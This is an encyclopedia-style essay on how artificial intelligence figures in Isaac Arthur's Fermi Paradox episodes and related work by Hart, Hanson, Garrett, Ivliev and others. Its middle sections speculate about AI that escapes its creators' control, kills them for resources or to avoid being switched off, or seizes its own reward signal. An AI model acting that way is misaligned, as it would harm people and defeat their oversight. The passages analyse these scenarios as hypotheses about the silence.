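# Artificial intelligence in Isaac Arthur's Fermi Paradox series

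## The series and the question it asks

*Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur* (SFIA) is a video and podcast series about the long-term future of humanity. Its subjects include space settlement, very large engineering projects, artificial intelligence and alien life. Isaac Arthur, who writes, produces and narrates the series, has a physics degree from Kent State University and served in the US Army from 2003 to 2010. Since 2023 he has been president of the National Space Society, an American organization that promotes space settlement. A typical episode lasts about half an hour. The podcast feed has about 1,100 entries, though many episodes appear twice, once in a narration-only version.

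One of the oldest topics in the series is the Fermi Paradox, the tension between the age and size of the galaxy and the absence of any visible alien civilization. AI appears in this discussion both as a danger that might end civilizations early and as something that might outlive them. Whether AI could explain why we see no aliens depends on an argument much older than the series.

### Where is everybody?

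The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. At lunch in 1950, Edward Teller and Herbert York were chatting about a *New Yorker* cartoon of aliens when Fermi suddenly asked, "Where is everybody?" (Science Meets Religion, *Where are the extraterrestrial civilizations?*, 2026). The Milky Way has a vast number of stars, and many are billions of years older than the Sun. If even a small share of them had produced technological species, some of those species should have become noticeable by now. Yet astronomers have found no signals, probes or large works of other civilizations. This observation, called the Great Silence, is puzzling only if there is good reason to expect signs of them.

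The astrophysicist Michael Hart gave such a reason in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975). He began with what he called Fact A, that there are no beings from outer space on Earth now. He then worked out how long a species would need to settle the galaxy. In his scenario, humans send expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light-years, and the colonies later send out their own. Every ship travels at a tenth of the speed of light. With no pauses between trips, the frontier would cross most of the galaxy in about 650,000 years. Pauses about as long as the voyages would roughly double the time. Hart concluded that other civilizations would have had ample time to arrive unless they set out less than 2 million years ago.

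The galaxy is about 10 billion years old, or 5,000 periods of 2 million years. If other starfaring species exist and are still on their way, the galaxy went through about 5,000 of these periods before producing the first such species, and humans followed within a single period. Hart thought this coincidence too remarkable to accept.

Hart had colonizing expeditions in mind, but later writers often apply his figures to uncrewed probes. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) does this, and treats 2 million years as Hart's upper limit. That limit is loose, because the total depends on how long each colony waits before it launches ships. But even if every colony waited a hundred times as long as its founding voyage had taken, crossing the galaxy would take about 66 million years, less than 1 percent of the galaxy's age.

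Hart also checked that a ship could carry enough fuel to reach this speed. At a tenth of light speed, a ship of mass *M* has a kinetic energy of about 0.005*Mc*². Fusing a mass *F* of hydrogen into helium releases about 0.007*Fc*², and Hart assumed that an engine could turn a third of this into motion. Equating the two gives *F* = 2.14*M*, so the ship and fuel together weigh 3.14*M*. Braking at the far end multiplies the starting mass by 3.14 again, so the ship must leave with about nine times its own weight in fuel. The energy is therefore within reach in principle, but the whole calculation also depends on a crew or a machine surviving the trip and then building an industry at the other end, which this does not show.

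### The Great Filter

Hart's answer was that humans are probably the first civilization in the galaxy. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) turned the puzzle into a question about humanity's future. He set out a path of nine steps: a suitable star system, self-reproducing molecules such as RNA, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present state, and an explosion of colonization across space. Specialists have a plausible account of how each step could happen, but if all those accounts were right, the sky should be full of visible civilizations. At least one step must therefore be far less likely than it looks, and Hanson calls this obstacle the Great Filter.

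Humanity's prospects depend heavily on where the filter lies. An early filter acts before a species reaches humanity's present stage. For instance, the origin of life may be extremely improbable, or the origin of the complex cell may be, since all plants, animals and fungi descend from one common ancestor. In that case humans have already passed the filter, and the silence is not evidence against their prospects. A late filter acts after a species has technology. Many species have then probably reached humanity's present stage, and practically none went on to fill the galaxy. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) point out in *The Great Filter* that the two cases also predict different observations. With a late filter, signs of simple life should be common and signs of advanced technology rare or missing.

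This means that finding life elsewhere could, oddly, be bad news for humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2008 that he hoped Mars would turn out to be sterile. If life had started independently on two neighbouring planets, its origin could hardly be the improbable step, and more of the filter would have to lie elsewhere, possibly in humanity's future. Hanson had already argued more generally that the easier it was for life to reach humanity's present stage, the worse humanity's prospects are.

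The filter can also be spread over many steps. Wilman and colleagues work through an example with nine hard biological steps and two further conditions, a suitable planetary system and a civilization that does not destroy itself. If each of the eleven has a probability of 1 percent, the chance that a given star produces a galaxy-settling civilization is 0.01¹¹, or 10⁻²². The observable universe has about 10²² stars, so the expected number of such civilizations is about one. Nearly all of this filter lies in the past, but a species that has reached technology still has only a 1 percent chance of surviving it, so a mostly early filter does not guarantee safety.

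Earth's history is of limited help in locating the filter. Hanson explained why with an analogy in which someone must pick five locks in order, by trial and error, within one hour. On average the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so almost every attempt fails. In the rare attempts that succeed, the last two locks each take about 0.24 hours, although one is ten times harder than the other. Earth is likewise a planet where every step succeeded, so a step that took a few hundred million years here could have been fairly hard or almost impossible.

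Some critics reject the whole puzzle, arguing that the search for aliens has barely begun. Wilman and colleagues answer that an explosion of colonization would have been easy to detect by now. That is a good reply if settlers rebuild stars and planets on the scale Hanson imagined. It is weaker if visitors are small and quiet, and Hanson granted that modest colonies in the asteroid belt could be hard to spot.

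AI is one of several candidates for a late filter, along with nuclear war, engineered disease and ecological collapse. The astronomer Michael Garrett made the case for AI in 2024. Like every other candidate, it has to explain why every civilization that got that far failed.

### One exception is enough

If the galaxy has many civilizations, a preference for staying at home can explain their absence from Earth only if all of them keep it, because one restless period on one planet would be enough to start the expansion. Hart considered a version of this explanation in which advanced beings devote themselves to spiritual contemplation. It might well explain why the inhabitants of a planet of Vega did not visit Earth in 600,000 BC. But cultures change, so it also has to explain why they did not come in any later millennium, and why no one came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair.

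An explanation of the silence must hold for every civilization, since one exception could fill the galaxy. SFIA calls this test "non-exclusivity". According to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), the physicist and novelist David Brin coined the name "Principle of non-Exclusiveness" for it.

If each of *N* civilizations stays at home with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them stay is *p* raised to the power *N*. With 10,000 civilizations, a number Hart used, and a 99.9 percent chance that each stays, the chance of a silent galaxy is about 1 in 22,000. For a 50 percent chance of silence, each would need about a 99.993 percent chance of staying. With only three civilizations, a 90 percent chance that each stays produces silence 73 percent of the time. A preference for staying at home can therefore explain the absence of a few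 neighbours if something else has already made civilizations rare.

Hanson applies the same reasoning within each society. Most of a population may be content to stay, but colonization needs only a minority that wants to leave and is free to go. When imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, competing peoples in Europe kept exploring. Hanson adds that the society must be competitive enough for its members to act on different views. A government with complete control might hold everyone back, but it would have to do so for millions of years and could not control other species.

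The astronomer David Kipping has extended the reasoning beyond the Milky Way. His deliberately simple model, described in Centauri Dreams, assumes that self-replicating technology spreads between galaxies at a tenth of light speed, beginning about 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang. If this had started in only one galaxy in 240,000, half of the universe's galaxies would be full by now.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that civilizations are independent. A law of nature that made interstellar travel impossible would stop all of them, however many there were. Preferences and politics can vary between civilizations, which is why Hart dismissed explanations based on them as a group. How the argument applies to AI therefore largely depends on whether the danger comes from the technology itself, wherever it is built, or from choices that some builders could make differently.

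### The Fermi Paradox episodes

Arthur came to the subject early with *Fermi Paradox Apocalypse How* (2015), which dealt with cataclysms including biological warfare, nuclear weapons and AI. *The Fermi Paradox Compendium* (2016) surveyed the popular solutions and their strengths and weaknesses. In June 2017, *Fermi Paradox Great Filters: Space and Time* began a run of episodes on particular filters, starting with reasons life might be uncommon. Other episodes each covered a single idea, such as the Dark Forest theory, in which civilizations keep silent for fear of one another, or the role of large moons. *The Fermi Paradox: Late Filters* covered species that destroy themselves or never manage to travel between the stars. Arthur was still adding to the series in April 2026, with *The Fermi Paradox: Human Uniqueness and Oddity*.

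The fullest catalogue is *The Fermi Paradox Compendium of Solutions & Terms* (2023), which lasts more than three hours and has over ninety alphabetical entries, from the Aestivation Hypothesis to the Zoo Hypothesis. Non-exclusivity gets about five and a half minutes, one of the longest entries. The entries on berserkers (probes that seek out and destroy life), post-biological civilizations and the technological singularity get about a minute and a half each. AI is a small part of the catalogue, though running time is a crude measure of importance.

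Two 2025 episodes rank the candidate explanations. *5 Fermi Paradox Explanations I Love, 7 That Fall Flat* has a short chapter on berserkers and "zombie AI", SFIA's name for machines that keep running after their makers are gone. It is unclear from the chapter titles which group this chapter belongs to. *The 10 Best Great Filters That Could Explain the Fermi Paradox* ranks the late filters first, but this may partly be because its countdown largely follows the order of history, from the conditions for life to the survival of technology.

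Machines also became the subject of whole episodes. *The Fermi Paradox & Zombie AI*, *Post-Biological Civilizations* and *Ancient Machine Monitors* appeared within seven weeks in spring 2025, and *Berserker Aliens* followed in January 2026. The table lists these and the broader episodes in which AI has a named part.

| Date | Episode | Question |
|---|---|---|
| May 4, 2015 | *Apocalypse How* | How do cataclysms, including AI, bear on the Fermi Paradox? |
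| April 10, 2025 | *Zombie AI* | Are rogue machines outlasting their creators, hidden in the galaxy? |
| May 11, 2025 | *Post-Biological Civilizations* | What is life "beyond flesh and bone"? |
| May 25, 2025 | *Ancient Machine Monitors* | Could ancient machines be guarding planets and civilizations? |
| May 31, 2025 | *5 Explanations I Love, 7 That Fall Flat* | Which explanations of the silence make sense? |
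| September 2, 2025 | *The 10 Best Great Filters* | Which filter, "from abiogenesis to AI", best explains the silence? |
| January 4, 2026 | *Berserker Aliens* | Are berserker probes hunting advanced life? |

Arthur publishes the episodes as video and audio, and little of their content is available in writing. For the episodes in the table, the written sources are titles, dates, brief descriptions, some chapter lists, and podcast transcripts that cover only the opening minutes. The exception among Arthur's episodes on AI is "Machine Rebellion" from 2017, which circulates as a long text in an unsigned repost. A description is good evidence of the question Arthur took up, but it is not a reliable guide to his answer.

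## AI as a Great Filter and the silence of machine civilizations

A species that builds AI more capable than itself could disappear from view in several ways. In mutual extinction, the makers and their machines both perish. In a machine takeover, the makers perish and the machines expand into space. In quiet survival, the machines last, with or without their makers, but astronomers on Earth cannot see them. Mutual extinction and quiet survival would both produce the Great Silence if practically every civilization met one of these fates. A machine takeover would instead fill the galaxy with machines.

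### Garrett's argument

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposed that nearly all technical civilizations collapse within about two centuries because AI arrives too early. The argument rests on five premises:

1. Other technical civilizations arise in the Milky Way, and each develops AI, and later superintelligent AI, early in its technical history.
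2. AI can destroy a civilization that lives on one planet. Rival groups may build it into their weapons, and its fast decisions may turn a small conflict into a nuclear war. A superintelligent AI might regard its makers as a drain on energy and space and release an engineered virus.
3. A species on several planets would be much safer. If AI destroyed one settlement, the others could learn from the disaster, and remote outposts could serve as test sites.
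4. AI matures first. It could pass human intelligence within decades, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take centuries.
5. Every civilization faces the same gap in pace.

If all five hold, a civilization sends out radio signals for only 100 to 200 years. Garrett puts this lifetime into the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilizations are broadcasting in the galaxy at any one time. Its shortest form is *N* = *R* × *L*, where *N* is that number, *R* is the rate at which such civilizations form, and *L* is how long each one broadcasts.

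Garrett's illustrative value for *R* is 0.01 per year, or one new civilization per century. It is the product of 0.1 for star formation and suitable planets, which astronomers know fairly well, and an optimistic 0.1 for the chances of life, intelligence and technology, which nobody knows. At this rate, *N* is 1 to 2 if civilizations last 100 to 200 years, and 10,000 if they last a million years.

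Radio telescopes cover only small patches of sky at a time and would probably miss one or two civilizations, so the result fits the searches so far, as do many other values. Garrett notes that biologists suggest figures many orders of magnitude below 0.1 for life, intelligence and technology. If the true figure were one in a million, *R* would be 10⁻⁷ per year. Even if civilizations lasted a million years, *N* would then be only 0.1, and AI would not be needed to explain the galaxy's silence.

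The filter must also have stopped every civilization that ever formed, not just those alive at one time. At one per century, 10 million would have formed in the last billion years alone. For a 50 percent chance that none escaped, each must have had less than about a 1 in 14 million chance of escaping, if their fates were independent. A war or an accident is unlikely to be that reliable. The argument therefore depends on the fifth premise, that something about AI makes the outcome nearly the same everywhere. The only evidence for that premise is humanity, whose own outcome is still unknown. The outcome might differ for a species with a second habitable planet close by, which could settle that planet long before it built advanced AI.

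Other planets may not be safe either. A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) pointed out that a superintelligent AI could reach a space colony before the settlers did, since it can tolerate much greater acceleration. Distance therefore protects colonists much less from such an AI than from a war or a virus on one planet.

### When makers and machines both perish

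Only some of the disasters in Garrett's second premise would destroy the AI as well as its makers. A nuclear war that destroys industry also stops the machines that depend on it, so both die out. An engineered virus kills the makers but leaves the AI in control of the planet. Garrett describes the demise of both biological and post-biological civilizations, but gives no reason why the AI should die in the virus scenario. War can cause mutual extinction only while AI is already dangerous but cannot yet run its own mines, factories and power stations.

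Superintelligent machines might also destroy themselves later. In the discussion under *AI x-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one contributor suggested that the machines might experiment with new physics and wreck everything in their neighbourhood. Another replied that this explanation fails if even one starship leaves in time, because those on board could work out what had happened and settle elsewhere. A blast that spread forever at the speed of light would catch the ship, but any such blast that started close enough for its light to have reached us would also have destroyed Earth.

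In *Technological Timebombs* (2022), Isaac Arthur asked whether the technologies needed to reach space and travel between the stars inevitably lead to catastrophe. Mutual extinction is most likely to pass the non-exclusivity test in this form. If star travel requires the dangerous technology, species that avoid it stay home and species that use it die. AI is a plausible example, since Garrett expects it to be a key tool for settling other planets. However, an AI able to build and run starships could also leave on one.

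Arthur put late filters first in *The 10 Best Great Filters*, but this is weak evidence that he considers them the strongest, because the countdown largely follows the order of history. A ranking by strength alone would be unlikely to match history so closely. The clearest exception to the historical order is long-term climate stability, which comes third although life needed it from the start. Arthur may still believe that later steps are harder, and the episode's description presents the list as a ranking. But first place covers all the dangers of advanced technology, and AI is only one of them.

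### When the machines expand

An AI that outlived its makers would itself be a technological civilization, so its absence from the sky would also need explaining. Hanson made this point in passing when he wrote that the disaster ahead of humanity could not be an unfriendly super-AI, "because that should be visible". *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, another LessWrong post, quotes the remark; "UFAI" stands for "unfriendly AI".

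Katja Grace developed the argument in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. If an AI escapes its creators' control and reshapes the reachable universe to suit its goals, its home star has passed the entire Great Filter, because dead matter there has led to something that spreads across space. This is true even if the AI's creators died out. If any earlier civilization had produced such an AI within reach of Earth, our part of the universe would already look different. AI takeovers of this kind must therefore be very rare, so they cannot be what stops most civilizations.

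Garrett supplies part of this objection himself. He observes that machines would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread through the galaxy. He treats the absence of civilizations that span star systems or galaxies as support for a Great Filter. That absence supports some kind of filter, but it counts against the idea that AI commonly kills its makers and carries on. Centauri Dreams drew the same distinction, arguing that a window of 100 to 200 years may apply to biological civilizations, but that the machines that replaced them should show up in searches.

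How visible machine civilizations would be depends on what they did. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) cites an infrared survey that looked for galaxies in which a civilization had turned much of the starlight into waste heat and found no obvious case. That result rules out only machines that use enormous amounts of energy. Kipping's model of spreading technology relies on a different sign, the presence of observers. Centauri Dreams explains that he uses "infection" in a purely mathematical sense, for a change that spreads by itself and leaves places unable to support observers. Probes that turned planets into computing material would qualify, whether or not they detected the inhabitants. In this model, the existence of people on Earth is enough to show that no such infection has reached it.

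The best reply to the expansion objection is that machines spreading at nearly the speed of light would become visible only shortly before they arrived. If a front of machines sets out from a distance *d* at speed *v*, its light arrives after *d*/*c* and the machines after *d*/*v*, so people at the destination could see it coming for *d*(1/*v* − 1/*c*). From 100,000 light-years away, roughly the width of the galaxy, a front moving at a tenth of light speed would be visible for 900,000 years before it arrived. At 99.9 percent of light speed, the warning would last only about 100 years. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* argued that a young civilization should therefore expect an empty sky even if AI takeovers are common, because nobody is left to observe the sky on planets the machines have reached, and the rest get almost no warning.

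Another commenter answered that this doesn't solve the puzzle. If fast takeovers were common, machines would have claimed most habitable planets long ago, and most civilizations that see no sign of others would have lived much earlier in cosmic history than humans do. Near-light speed can explain why nobody sees the machines coming, but not why they haven't arrived. It would also be very hard to engineer, because a probe at 99.9 percent of light speed carries over 4,000 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram as one at a tenth of light speed, and it still has to stop.

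The LessWrong post on AI x-risk takes the reply further and imagines an AI that travels faster than light. The first such AI could take over the universe so quickly that anyone alive to wonder about the silence must be among the first civilizations. This would remove most of the puzzle, but known physics gives no reason to expect faster-than-light travel, as the post concedes.

Another reply is that some machines may not want to expand. One commenter on the UFAI post gave the example of wireheading, where an AI takes control of its own reward signal and has no further use for the outside world. Whether this is believable depends on why the AI killed its makers. Garrett's superintelligence kills them because they use energy and space, and a machine with that motive has an equally good reason to want the resources around other stars. A machine that killed only to avoid being switched off might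 be content to stay where it was.

### When the machines stay quiet

Explanations of this kind do not require anyone to die. Arthur's *Post-Biological Civilizations* (2025) explores what becomes of identity and purpose when minds no longer need bodies. Its longest chapter, at almost ten minutes, is about the Fermi Paradox.

Garrett himself moved towards quiet survival a year after his paper on AI as a filter. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, suggested that advanced civilizations may be common and long-lived but detectable only briefly, because they keep replacing their technology. He assumes that a technology improves about a millionfold between the point at which other civilizations could first detect it and the point at which its users have moved on to something undetectable. Under steady exponential growth, the detectable period is

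τ = ln(*K*max/*K*min)/α,

where *K*max/*K*min is that factor of a million and α is the growth rate. A millionfold improvement takes about 20 doublings, so the window lasts about 20 doubling times. If technology doubles in capability every 100 years, the window is 2,000 years. With a doubling time of 25 years it is 500 years, and with 5 years it is 100. For a machine civilization that doubles its capability every year, it is only 20 years. At the illustrative rate of one new civilization per century, the galaxy would then contain an average of 0.2 detectable civilizations.

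The model works best for radio signals, since human broadcasting has changed within 50 years from a few powerful transmitters to billions of weak, highly directional devices. The model is less convincing if civilizations grow at different rates, a possibility Garrett acknowledges. If 99 percent of civilizations have 20-year windows and 1 percent have 2,000-year windows, the slow minority doubles the number astronomers should expect to detect. A change in radio technology also doesn't hide probes or large structures. Garrett recommends looking for waste heat from large structures, which implies that some advanced civilizations would remain visible.

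In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, the cosmologist Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio argue that biological intelligence is probably a brief phase. Brains have chemical limits on size and processing power that computers do not share, so machines may overtake humans within a century or two and then continue for billions of years. Any aliens we detected would therefore most likely be electronic, and might live in deep space, where building large objects is easier. Rees and Livio think such long-lived machines would not make the silence harder to explain, because there might be nothing large to find. Natural selection gave living things a drive to survive and compete, but machines that design their successors need not be aggressive or expansionist, and might spend a billion years in quiet contemplation.

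"Need not" is too weak a claim to explain the silence. Hart's objection to contemplative aliens, that every one of them would have to remain contemplative forever, also applies to contemplative machines. Machines may also be subject to natural selection. If they copy themselves, the copies differ, and some versions make more copies than others, those versions will become more common, whatever the first designers intended. Rees and Livio also conclude that humans will be unable to understand the machines' motives, which makes it hard to be confident that all the machines are peaceful and sedentary.

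Other writers have proposed more specific reasons for machines or uploaded minds to stay quiet, such as withdrawal into virtual worlds, where a civilization could have any experience it liked without leaving home. A commenter on *AI x-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* asked what would happen if 99.9 percent of a population did this and the other 0.1 percent preferred to have as many children as possible. If the majority stayed constant and the minority doubled every century, the minority would be larger after 1,000 years. It could also leave and found its own civilization. Preventing this would require active and permanent enforcement in every civilization.

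Miniaturization gives a civilization a more practical motive for staying home. Under John Smart's transcension hypothesis, which Ivliev discusses, advanced civilizations turn inward towards denser and more efficient computing. Components that are close together exchange signals faster, so spreading to another star would slow down a mind that valued speed. But a single disaster could destroy a civilization concentrated in one place. Ivliev argues that such a civilization could spend nearly all its resources on dense computing and still send a few backups to other stars.

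Another proposal is that civilizations are waiting for a colder universe. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to temperature, so the same store of energy could support far more computation in the distant future. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed in 2017 that old civilizations may be dormant for this reason. Charles Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that there is no special point in postponing computation. Even if waiting does help, a dormant civilization has a reason to guard its fuel, because stars radiate away energy it will want later and any neighbour that stays active can take what is left. It would presumably leave machines at work, and those should be noticeable.

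In *The Fermi Paradox & The Hivemind Dilemma*, Arthur (2025) asked whether the path to shared consciousness might answer the paradox. This explanation is less vulnerable to Hanson's argument about restless minorities, which assumes a society whose members can disagree and leave. A true hive mind has no such members. It also has a reason to stay small. A signal would take 200,000 years to cross the galaxy and return, so a mind spread that widely could hardly think as one. Arthur's chapters on "cognitive horizon limits" and "fragmented minds" suggest that he takes up this problem. The delay could explain why hive minds are absent from most of the galaxy, but every other kind of civilization would still be free to expand.

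### Quiet expansion

Ivliev accepts that advanced machines may be hard to see but doubts that they would all stay at home. For him, the decisive threshold is what he calls autonomous AI-cosmoindustry, the point at which AI can run, repair and extend industry beyond the home planet with little help from biological beings. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from it. After that, he argues, at least some civilizations would send out probes carrying archives, genomes and instruments, as insurance against disaster at home.

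Sending probes as insurance would take few resources. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 percent of light speed has a kinetic energy of about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, roughly the energy of the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre near Earth in nine hours. About 10,000 target systems lie within 100 light-years, so one launch a year would cover them all in 10,000 years. If each successful probe built two or three more from local material, the number of probes could reach between a million and a billion within a few million years.

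Ivliev expresses the decision to build backups as *pV* > *c*. Here *p* is the chance per billion years that a local catastrophe destroys a civilization without backups, *V* is the value it places on its survival and knowledge, and *c* is the share of its energy that the backups use. Since *c* is tiny, almost any concern for the future should justify building them. The inequality leaves out the chance that the backups fail and the risk that they develop into rivals. A cautious AI might decide against backups because of the second risk, although Ivliev expects it to limit how far the probes can copy themselves. His argument requires only some civilizations to build backups.

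He disagrees here with Rees and Livio, and also with the astronomer Sergei Popov, who argued in 2026 that rational AI would abandon galactic expansion because the main motives for expansion are prestige and romance. Ivliev replies that what is rational depends on an agent's goals, so an AI that sees no point in an empire might still want a backup.

Ivliev concludes that old civilizations beyond the threshold probably never arose within reach of the Solar System. His reasoning meets the non-exclusivity test better than any theory in which every machine stays at home, but it relies on evidence that is still missing. Quiet probes would be hard to detect, so their apparent absence proves little, and Ivliev describes searches for alien artifacts as underdeveloped. A small inactive probe on the Moon or among the asteroids could easily have escaped notice. He therefore recommends searching lunar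 surfaces, stable orbits and the asteroids that share a planet's orbit, where finding nothing would be much stronger evidence than a lack of radio signals.

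## Self-replicating probes, berserkers and abandoned machines

Ivliev expects a cautious AI to limit how far its probes can copy themselves. Without a limit, copies of a single probe could eventually reach every star in the galaxy. That possibility makes the Great Silence harder to explain, but it has also inspired the most violent explanation, in which machines destroy each civilization soon after it appears.

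### How one probe becomes billions

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in theory how a machine could reproduce. It carries a set of instructions, follows them to build a second machine, and then copies the instructions into it. Von Neumann did not apply this to spaceflight himself, as Centauri Dreams notes. Robert Freitas did so in 1980 with a design for a probe called REPRO, which Centauri Dreams' *Probing the Galaxy* (2022) describes:

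1. The ship brakes at its target star and lands a robot factory on a moon of a gas giant planet.
2. Robots mine the moon and process the ore. Others make parts, from bolts to computer chips, and enlarge the factory.
3. Balloon-like robots float in the planet's atmosphere and collect fuel.
4. The finished factory builds a new probe every 500 years, and each new probe can do the same at another star.

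If every probe builds one copy of itself, the number of probes doubles each round. After 37 rounds, one probe has become 2³⁷, or about 137 billion, more than enough for a galaxy of roughly 100 billion stars. At 500 years per round, building them all takes 18,500 years. A probe moving at a tenth of light speed needs a million years to cross the galaxy, so travel takes up most of the time. The engineer Alex Ellery reached a similar result in 2022, with a total of 424 billion probes after 24 generations if each probe makes three copies.

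Building time matters more if probes fly only to the next star. If each trip covers 5 light-years and is followed by 500 years of building, crossing the galaxy takes 11 million years, 10 million of them spent building. This is still only about 0.1 percent of the galaxy's age. Centauri Dreams cites a calculation by the astronomer Jason Wright that even probes as slow as the Voyager spacecraft could reach every star within 2 billion years.

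All this assumes that someone can build a self-replicating probe. Marinko (2026) is sceptical in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*. A reader of *Probing the Galaxy* pointed to computer chips as a particular difficulty, because the industry that makes them may be very hard to shrink. Living things can copy themselves, but the only known system that can both reproduce and build spacecraft is human industrial society, and nobody knows how small a version of it could work.

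### Tipler's argument and the case for restraint

The physicist Frank Tipler used self-replication to strengthen Hart's argument. A civilization looking for others would pay for only a few probes, because the copies would cost it nothing. The probes would reach every star in the galaxy within about 300 million years and could easily make themselves known. Tipler suggested that one could put a "Drink Coca-Cola" sign a thousand miles across into orbit. *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist* (Tipler, 1981) argues that humans are the only intelligent species because the Solar System contains no such probe.

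*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) estimates that between 100 and 100 billion probes should be in the Solar System today. It multiplies the number of societies that have ever existed in the galaxy by the share that launch probes, the number of missions each launches, and the fraction of stars each mission reaches. Even the low figure assumes 100,000 societies, counting colonies separately, so the estimate mainly shows that numerous civilizations are hard to reconcile with self-replicating probes.

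Several scientists replied to Tipler in letters that *Physics Today* published in March 1982 under the heading "Extraterrestrial intelligence". Frank Drake, who devised the Drake equation, calculated that launching one probe at a tenth of light speed would take about as much energy as the United States produced in a century. Tipler answered that fusion fuel would make this far cheaper, and that a probe travelling at 30 kilometres per second would cost only 3 to 30 billion dollars. Crossing the galaxy at that speed would take about a billion years, which is slow but still leaves plenty of time. Michael Gerver, a fusion researcher, doubted that any species would spend such a sum on a project whose benefits would arrive 10,000 years later. He may be right about most species, but a single species willing to spend it would be enough for Tipler's argument.

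*Fermi and Lotka* (2018) offers the less psychological objection that probes would face hazards just as living species do, and most lines might die out before spreading far. This weakens the argument if few civilizations ever launched probes, but if many did, it would take only one surviving line to spread widely.

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that intelligent beings would see the danger of such machines and refuse to build them. *Cosmological thinking* (2010) reports their calculation that the unchecked descendants of a single probe could convert the entire mass of the galaxy into copies within 2 million years. *The Berserker Hypothesis* (Felton, 2022) quotes Sagan and Newman's conclusion that any technical civilization should therefore prevent the construction of such probes "with very high reliability". They argued that civilizations would also destroy any replicators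 they came across.

A ban on self-replicating probes would be hard to enforce reliably. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, objects that civilizations are not unified, and that with sufficiently advanced technology a handful of people could build a probe illegally. Policing the whole galaxy would also require a presence near every star, which is hard to achieve without the machines the ban forbids.

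Safeguards might also make the probes acceptable. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* describes Ellery's proposal for a built-in cap on the number of times a machine can replicate. Ellery estimates that a cap of 24 generations would still allow probes to fill the galaxy. A copying error could remove the cap, but Wiley thinks this risk is small because filling the galaxy takes about 100 billion copies, while a human body goes through 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer.

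Wiley's comparison covers only the initial spread. If every probe then replaced itself once every 10,000 years, after a billion years the total number of replications would match the number of cell divisions in a human body. Engineers may well achieve better accuracy than cells do, but they would have to maintain it for a very long time. Sagan and Newman give a good reason for most civilizations to hold back, but their argument doesn't show that all of them would.

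### Five kinds of machine

*Self Replicating Machines* (Isaac Arthur, 2016) discussed von Neumann probes, grey goo and berserkers, with a focus on exploring and settling space. All three copy themselves, but for different purposes. Isaac Arthur's website defines grey goo as a mass of trillions of tiny replicating machines that have run out of control. The site also describes a "hegemonizing swarm", which turns all available matter into more of itself or into some other product. Later episodes added zombie AI and machine monitors, which may or may not be able to reproduce.

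| Machine | Goal | Intelligence needed | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann probe | Explore, make contact or prepare for settlers | Enough to run mines and factories alone for centuries | Old mines, industrial waste, perhaps a probe in every system |
| Grey goo | More copies of itself | Very little | Asteroids or whole planets turned into machines |
| Berserker | Destroy life or civilizations | Enough to recognize targets and overcome their defences | Ruined planets |
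| Zombie AI | Its makers' last orders, or whatever those have drifted into | Anything from a simple routine to a full mind | Signals, waste heat or working machines with no living users |
| Machine monitor | Watch or guard a place or a civilization | Enough to recognize what it is watching for | A small, quiet object nearby |

Grey goo is the easiest of these to rule out locally, because the planets and asteroids are still here. It also shows that a machine can be extremely destructive without being clever. A berserker's task is harder, because it must tell a civilization from a natural radio source, reach it across interstellar space and defeat beings who may see it coming.

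### The berserker explanation

Fred Saberhagen's first berserker story appeared in 1963, and David Brin brought the idea into the scientific debate twenty years later. The subtitle of Isaac Arthur's *Berserker Aliens* calls such probes the deadliest answer to the paradox. "Deadliest" describes what the theory would mean for humanity, not how likely it is. As an explanation of the silence, it has five premises:

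1. At least one civilization builds self-replicating probes to destroy others, or builds harmless ones that later become destroyers.
2. The probes spread through the galaxy and keep working for as long as new civilizations appear.
3. They notice each new civilization early, for instance by its radio signals.
4. They destroy it before it can spread.
5. Astronomers on Earth can see neither the probes nor their makers.

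The first premise is the theory's great strength. Most explanations of the silence fail if a single civilization behaves differently, but here one civilization with deadly probes would be enough to silence the galaxy. Brin supposed that one civilization in 100, 1,000 or 10,000 might be paranoid enough to put bombs on its probes and send them after any unfamiliar radio source. *The 'Great Silence'*, a lecture summary of Brin's 1983 paper, concludes that deadly probes are consistent with all the facts, without the need to assume that life is rare or that aliens dislike travel.

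One of those facts is that life has been evolving on Earth for more than three billion years. Brin notes this in *Xenology* and adds that the fossil record shows no sign that visitors introduced new plants or animals for most of that time. Berserkers that attacked all life would have had plenty of time to sterilize the planet. Any berserkers must therefore ignore forests and dinosaurs and react only to technology. Felton treats Brin's ideas about past mass extinctions as possible evidence of berserkers. But Brin suggested that alien settlers at war with one another might have caused the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, and ranked the idea near the bottom of the list of possibilities.

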